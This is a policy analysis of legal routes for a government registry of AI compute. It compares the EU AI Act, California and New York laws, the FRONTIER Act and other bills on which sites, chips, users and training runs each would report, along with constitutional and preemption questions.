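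States compete for data centers, and a developer that dislikes the condition may build elsewhere. The federal government can't order states to adopt the condition, but it could offer money to those that do or share the registry's data with them. States would have to apply the condition mainly to new agreements, because adding it to an existing one could breach the contract.

Public land gives the federal government more direct control. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centers. As the landlord, it can write reporting and inspection duties into the lease and require the tenant to impose them on its customers. Leases could supply the information for almost every field of a registry entry, but only for the few sites on public land.

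Permits are less suitable for this because an agency can usually demand only information relevant to the law it administers. An air regulator can ask about gas turbines and how often they run, but not which developer rents the chips. If it made that disclosure a permit condition, the company could challenge the condition without giving up its application.

Government contracts could require the developers themselves to report their sites, chips and large training runs. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But $200 million is only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a company that strongly objected could afford to give up the contract.

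A reporting clause in every federal contract would also have to relate to procurement. When President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts blocked the rule because procurement law didn't clearly support it. A clause limited to contracts for AI and cloud services would be easier to defend, since a government that depends on a supplier's computing capacity has an obvious reason to ask where that capacity is and who else uses it.

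## New laws that require reporting

Officials who rely on older laws have to show that training compute is a matter of defense, energy or exports. Newer laws avoid this requirement because legislators wrote them for AI developers. But the legislators mainly wanted to know how developers manage risk, so a registry office would learn who trains large models and find out very little about the chips they use.

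### The EU's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act is the only law compared here under which officials receive a compute figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means giving an estimate of its training compute. The developer must also document the compute, training time and energy used, and give the Commission this documentation on request.

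Developers usually plan a large run months ahead, so most would owe the notice before training begins. But if a developer decided on a Monday to start a run on 100,000 H100s that same day, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on Thursday and reach about 4.8 × 10²⁵ by the time the notice was due, two weeks after that Monday.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can send a developer a binding request for the documentation or anything else it needs to check compliance. If the developer refuses or supplies false information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

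A registry would still have large gaps if it relied on these notices. The required documentation covers how much compute a run used, but not which data centers it used. Providers of models that were already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A US company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in Europe would generally not have to file a notice.

### California, New York and Illinois

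California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The developer has more duties if it and its affiliates earned over $500 million in the previous year.

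These developers publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. None of them has to disclose how much compute it used to train a model. An official can infer from one of these reports that the model passed 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the company also publishes them for its smaller models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on safety disclosures and incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Large developers must register with the state and identify their owners and contacts. A registry office could use that information to reach the right person with questions about a training run, but the registration doesn't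 cover chips, clusters or sites.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models for the EU market | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Much the same developers |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Compute figure | Yes | No | No |
| Sites or clusters | No | No | No |
| Timing | Two weeks after the developer knows | At release, and after incidents | The same, plus registration |
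| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| What the public sees | A list of the largest models | Safety plans and model reports | Safety plans |

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of whether a developer follows its own safeguards. No other state requires one, and the audit doesn't involve counting chips.

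California's first year under SB 53 offers some evidence on how well such laws work. *Trust but Verify*, a review by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting the state verify their claims. The review recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the system for years.

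Outside estimates of compute are too rough to show whether a developer near 10²⁶ FLOP is right to consider itself exempt. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It told the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. A compute registry would be one way to make that verification possible.

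### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill has the same gap as the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department before developing, deploying or operating a model above 10²⁶ operations. The statement would give the company's names, its US offices, its main owners and three contacts. Commerce would publish a list of the developers that had filed.

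A developer would have 90 days to file after it first qualified as large. A company with enough revenue and spending could qualify by starting its first big run on 100,000 H100s. That run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days, two months before the company had to register. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the fine would be negligible for a developer that size, and the threat of a court injunction would matter more.

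The bill's definition of a large developer also leaves out some well-funded companies. To qualify, a company and its affiliates must, over the previous three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a model using 10²⁷ operations without registering. This is a serious omission for early warning, because outsiders also see fewer signs of what a developer without customers is doing.

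One clause could still let Commerce collect compute figures. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organization to assess how they manage risk. The organization would report at least every six months, and the developer would then send Commerce a response with any additional information that Commerce requires by regulation. Commerce could use this requirement to ask for the number of chips, the sites and the size of each large training run. A developer might object that those facts have too little to do with the assessment, so Congress would do better to add them to the disclosure statement.

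The bill's future is uncertain. Its sponsors introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). His co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text wasn't available at the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

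### Other federal proposals

Two bills from Senator Mark Warner would fill different parts of a registry. The Secure AI Act, S.5061, would create the public registry of frontier models at NIST and give the National Security Agency access to each covered model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding explain that the bill defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks instead of by compute. That would cover small specialized models that a compute threshold misses. But a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it has trained and tested it, and would have to register the model only before putting it on the market. The bill would give a compute registry the names of some models, but it would not require developers to report how much compute they used.

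The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, would help much more with the list of sites. It covers every data center with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not the site is used for AI. At a PUE of 1.2, 25 MW can power about 15,000 H100s or 9,500 B200s. The B200s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months, so the threshold is low enough to include most single sites that matter for frontier training.

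Owners of new sites would have to submit estimates of their electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. Officials would therefore learn of a new cluster before it opened, whereas EIA's planned survey would report it the following year. Existing sites would report annually, and the government would publish the reports. Fines would run up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 for deliberate violations. The bill would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a required disclosure.

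The site reports wouldn't include the number of AI chips or the names of tenants. A separate tax provision would apply to sites that have at least one graphics processor and use 20% or more of the facility for AI, but the bill doesn't specify how to measure the 20%. It also doesn't name a federal agency to collect the fines. In July, King & Spalding thought neither Warner bill was likely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

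Proposals from outside Congress concentrate on how companies develop and test models. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which evaluators registered with Commerce would assess developers and their models. The draft also calls for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Business Today, citing Politico. That account does not mention reporting of chips or training compute. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Knowing how much of the research AI does could help officials judge how fast a developer is advancing, but it would not replace a count of the developer's chips.

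The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to carry a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else. This would help detect smuggling and support registry entries for sites abroad. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would add almost nothing to a domestic registry. Congress might take up the idea soon, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defense bill.

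### Who should have to report

Most of these proposals require developers to report, since they have the best information about training runs. The objection is that they also have the most to gain from hiding a run. Officials will miss any run that a developer doesn't report unless they have another source of information.

Cloud providers could be that source, since they have less reason to conceal a run. But Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in Harvard's law and technology journal, that a customer can get around them by splitting up a project, renting through shell companies, using stolen identity documents or buying access to an account that someone else has already verified. These methods are easier for a small customer than for one that needs 30,000 chips for three months, because a provider will want to know who is paying a bill of well over $100 million.

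A reporting duty on cloud providers also misses developers that own their chips. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would solve this by barring a chartered company from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems running on it. Every provider would then be independent of the developers using its chips. But breaking up companies such as Google to get better records would go far beyond what a registry needs.

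Placing the duty on whoever owns the chips would be simpler. A law could require any owner of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to report how many it has, where they are and which customers use more than 1,000 of them. The same rule would cover both cloud companies and developers with their own data centers. In the Ohio example, the cloud company would report its 50,000 H100s and name the developer as the user of 30,000.

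If Congress imposed only one new reporting duty, placing it on chip owners would fill more of the registry than placing it on chip sellers, whose reports would leave the user and training-run fields empty. Sellers would be the easiest group to supervise because there are so few of them, and their delivery figures would reveal an owner that failed to report. They could supply those figures voluntarily as a check on the owners' reports.

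### Before or after a run

Early warning requires a report before or during training. California requires developers to publish a report at release, which may be months after the training run ended. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required notice up to six months ahead.

Companies have two reasonable objections to early notice. Plans change, so officials would receive many reports of runs that a developer later shrinks, delays or cancels. Competitors could also learn from a leaked notice when to expect a new model. Reports filed after the run are more accurate, because the developer can use measured chip-hours instead of a forecast.

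A law could require one report when training starts and another after it ends. In the first, the developer would state only that it expects the run to pass the threshold, where the run is taking place and roughly when it will end, which would give competitors little they could use. Within 30 days of finishing, the developer would report the total compute, replacing the forecast with a measurement.

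### Fixed and adjustable thresholds

A fixed threshold is predictable, but it goes out of date. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so a law aimed at a few companies today could cover dozens within a few years. Better algorithms can cause the opposite problem by leaving the threshold too high.

Legislators have taken different approaches to updating the thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, while California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, which decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. This would protect smaller companies from an agency that wanted to expand its authority. It would also prevent Commerce from lowering the threshold in response to advances in algorithms, even though the bill instructs it to consider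 them.

A registry can use a lower threshold than a safety law because filing a short form costs a company far less than hiring an auditor. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would match the EU's, so developers that sell in Europe would already have the figures. Officials would also see which companies were approaching 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Public entries and trade secrets

Public entries let outsiders find mistakes. Residents may know that a building is empty, and researchers can compare a reported capacity with satellite images. Confidential entries protect sites from attackers and companies from competitors. A voluntary registry has to promise confidentiality partly so that companies will report, but a government that can fine companies for failing to report has less need to make that promise.

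The main legal risk concerns trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret data were property, and that the government could owe the company compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when the law made no such promise. A registry law should therefore specify from the start which fields will become public.

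Publishing a large site's power gives away little, because anyone who buys satellite images can estimate it, but the start date of a training run or the utilization a developer achieves could be valuable to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from the reports they publish, as long as they explained the removal and sent Commerce the complete version. A registry could similarly publish each site's county, owner and rounded power figure, and share details of training runs only with officials.

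### Searches and compelled speech

Companies and their customers could also challenge compulsory reporting under the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment protects people from being made to speak. Lu examines both objections to duties on cloud providers and concludes that the outcome depends mostly on what the government demands.

The search objection begins with customers' expectation of privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data. They also offer "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to keep data hidden from the provider even while chips process it. A customer that pays for this protection can reasonably argue that its training data are private.

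Lu reasons that customers probably have no protected privacy in a provider's billing records of how much compute they buy, or in its usage logs. This argument relies on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy in the phone numbers they dial because they share them with the phone company. The court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which protected phone location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. A company's quarterly chip-hours reveal nothing comparable, so Lu's conclusion seems sound for a registry's basic fields.

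The legal risk also depends on whether providers must search for information. US law requires online services to report images of child abuse that they find, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google hadn't acted as a government agent when it voluntarily scanned a customer's files. A law that ordered cloud providers to inspect customers' training data could make them government agents, and their inspections would then be subject to the Fourth Amendment. Requiring them to report only records they already keep for billing carries much less risk.

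Legislators can reduce the remaining risk by letting a company contest a demand before penalties begin. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A registry law could give companies two weeks to ask a judge to review a demand.

Companies could object on free-speech grounds that a reporting duty forces them to say something they would prefer not to. Courts apply a lenient test when a business has to disclose uncontroversial facts that are not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu expects a report of a training run's time and amount of compute to pass that test. A court would probably be stricter if a provider had to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because that judgment would be an opinion.

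A 2024 federal appeals court ruling gives some support to that distinction. The court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Those reports required companies to take positions on contested subjects, and the number of B200s in a building is not contested in the same way.

Requiring providers to break their own encryption would be the hardest demand to defend. Lu argues that it would force them to write code that contradicts their public commitments to privacy. Others reply that such code is a tool and expresses nothing. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone. Investigators got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled the question.

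Lu admits that the facts easiest to demand may be poor evidence of danger, though that matters less for a registry than for a safety rule. No court has yet ruled on compulsory compute reporting, so all of this is still a prediction.

### Federal override of state laws

States could adopt a registry before Congress does, but a federal law might override it. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The ban would cover disclosures about a model's training if they relate to catastrophic risk, so it would probably block a state law that made developers report large training runs as a safety measure.

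The ban would apply only to duties on companies that build, train or own AI models, and it would exempt general laws that don't target those companies. A state could probably still require every data center above 25 MW to report its power and chips for grid planning. Amazon and Google would have to comply like any other data center owner, even though they also develop models.

Trahan's outline would change the ban into a minimum standard, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. It isn't obvious how a court would apply that test to compute reporting. A duty to count chips adds information without directly making any model safer, so a company could argue that it is different from the federal law but not more protective. The bill could settle this with a sentence expressly preserving state compute reporting.

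Industry groups want a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly AI would spread. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, also warned that states could define the same products differently. States could avoid most of that problem for compute reporting by accepting one common form.

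Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, replied that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also criticized a proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the wider package of AI bills, while Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no end date.

President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel a state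 law this way. The courts haven't settled the question. Colorado replaced its AI law before any judge ruled on the lawsuits against it.

### Which fields each route would fill

| Route | Sites and power | Chips and owner | User | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Developer's name, without its sites | Compute and training time above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California and New York laws | No | No | Developer's name, without its sites | A sign that a model passed 10²⁶ FLOP |
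| FRONTIER Act | No | No, unless Commerce adds them for the largest developers | Developer's name and owners | The same sign, with no figure |
| NIST model registry | No | No | Developer's name | Released models only |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Yes, from 25 MW | No | No | No |
| Chip Security Act | Approximate location, abroad only | Exported chips | No | No |
| Duty on chip owners | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large customers | Chip-hours and dates, if the law requires them |
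| Duty on chip sellers | Delivery address | Chips and first buyer | No | No |

The last two rows are design options that none of the bills described here includes. The existing proposals would not record who uses each site, which is also the field that outsiders find hardest to fill. Congress could add this to the data center bill by also requiring disclosure of the name of each customer that uses more than 1,000 AI chips at the site. The bill would already cancel the confidentiality agreements that now prevent many landlords from naming their tenants.
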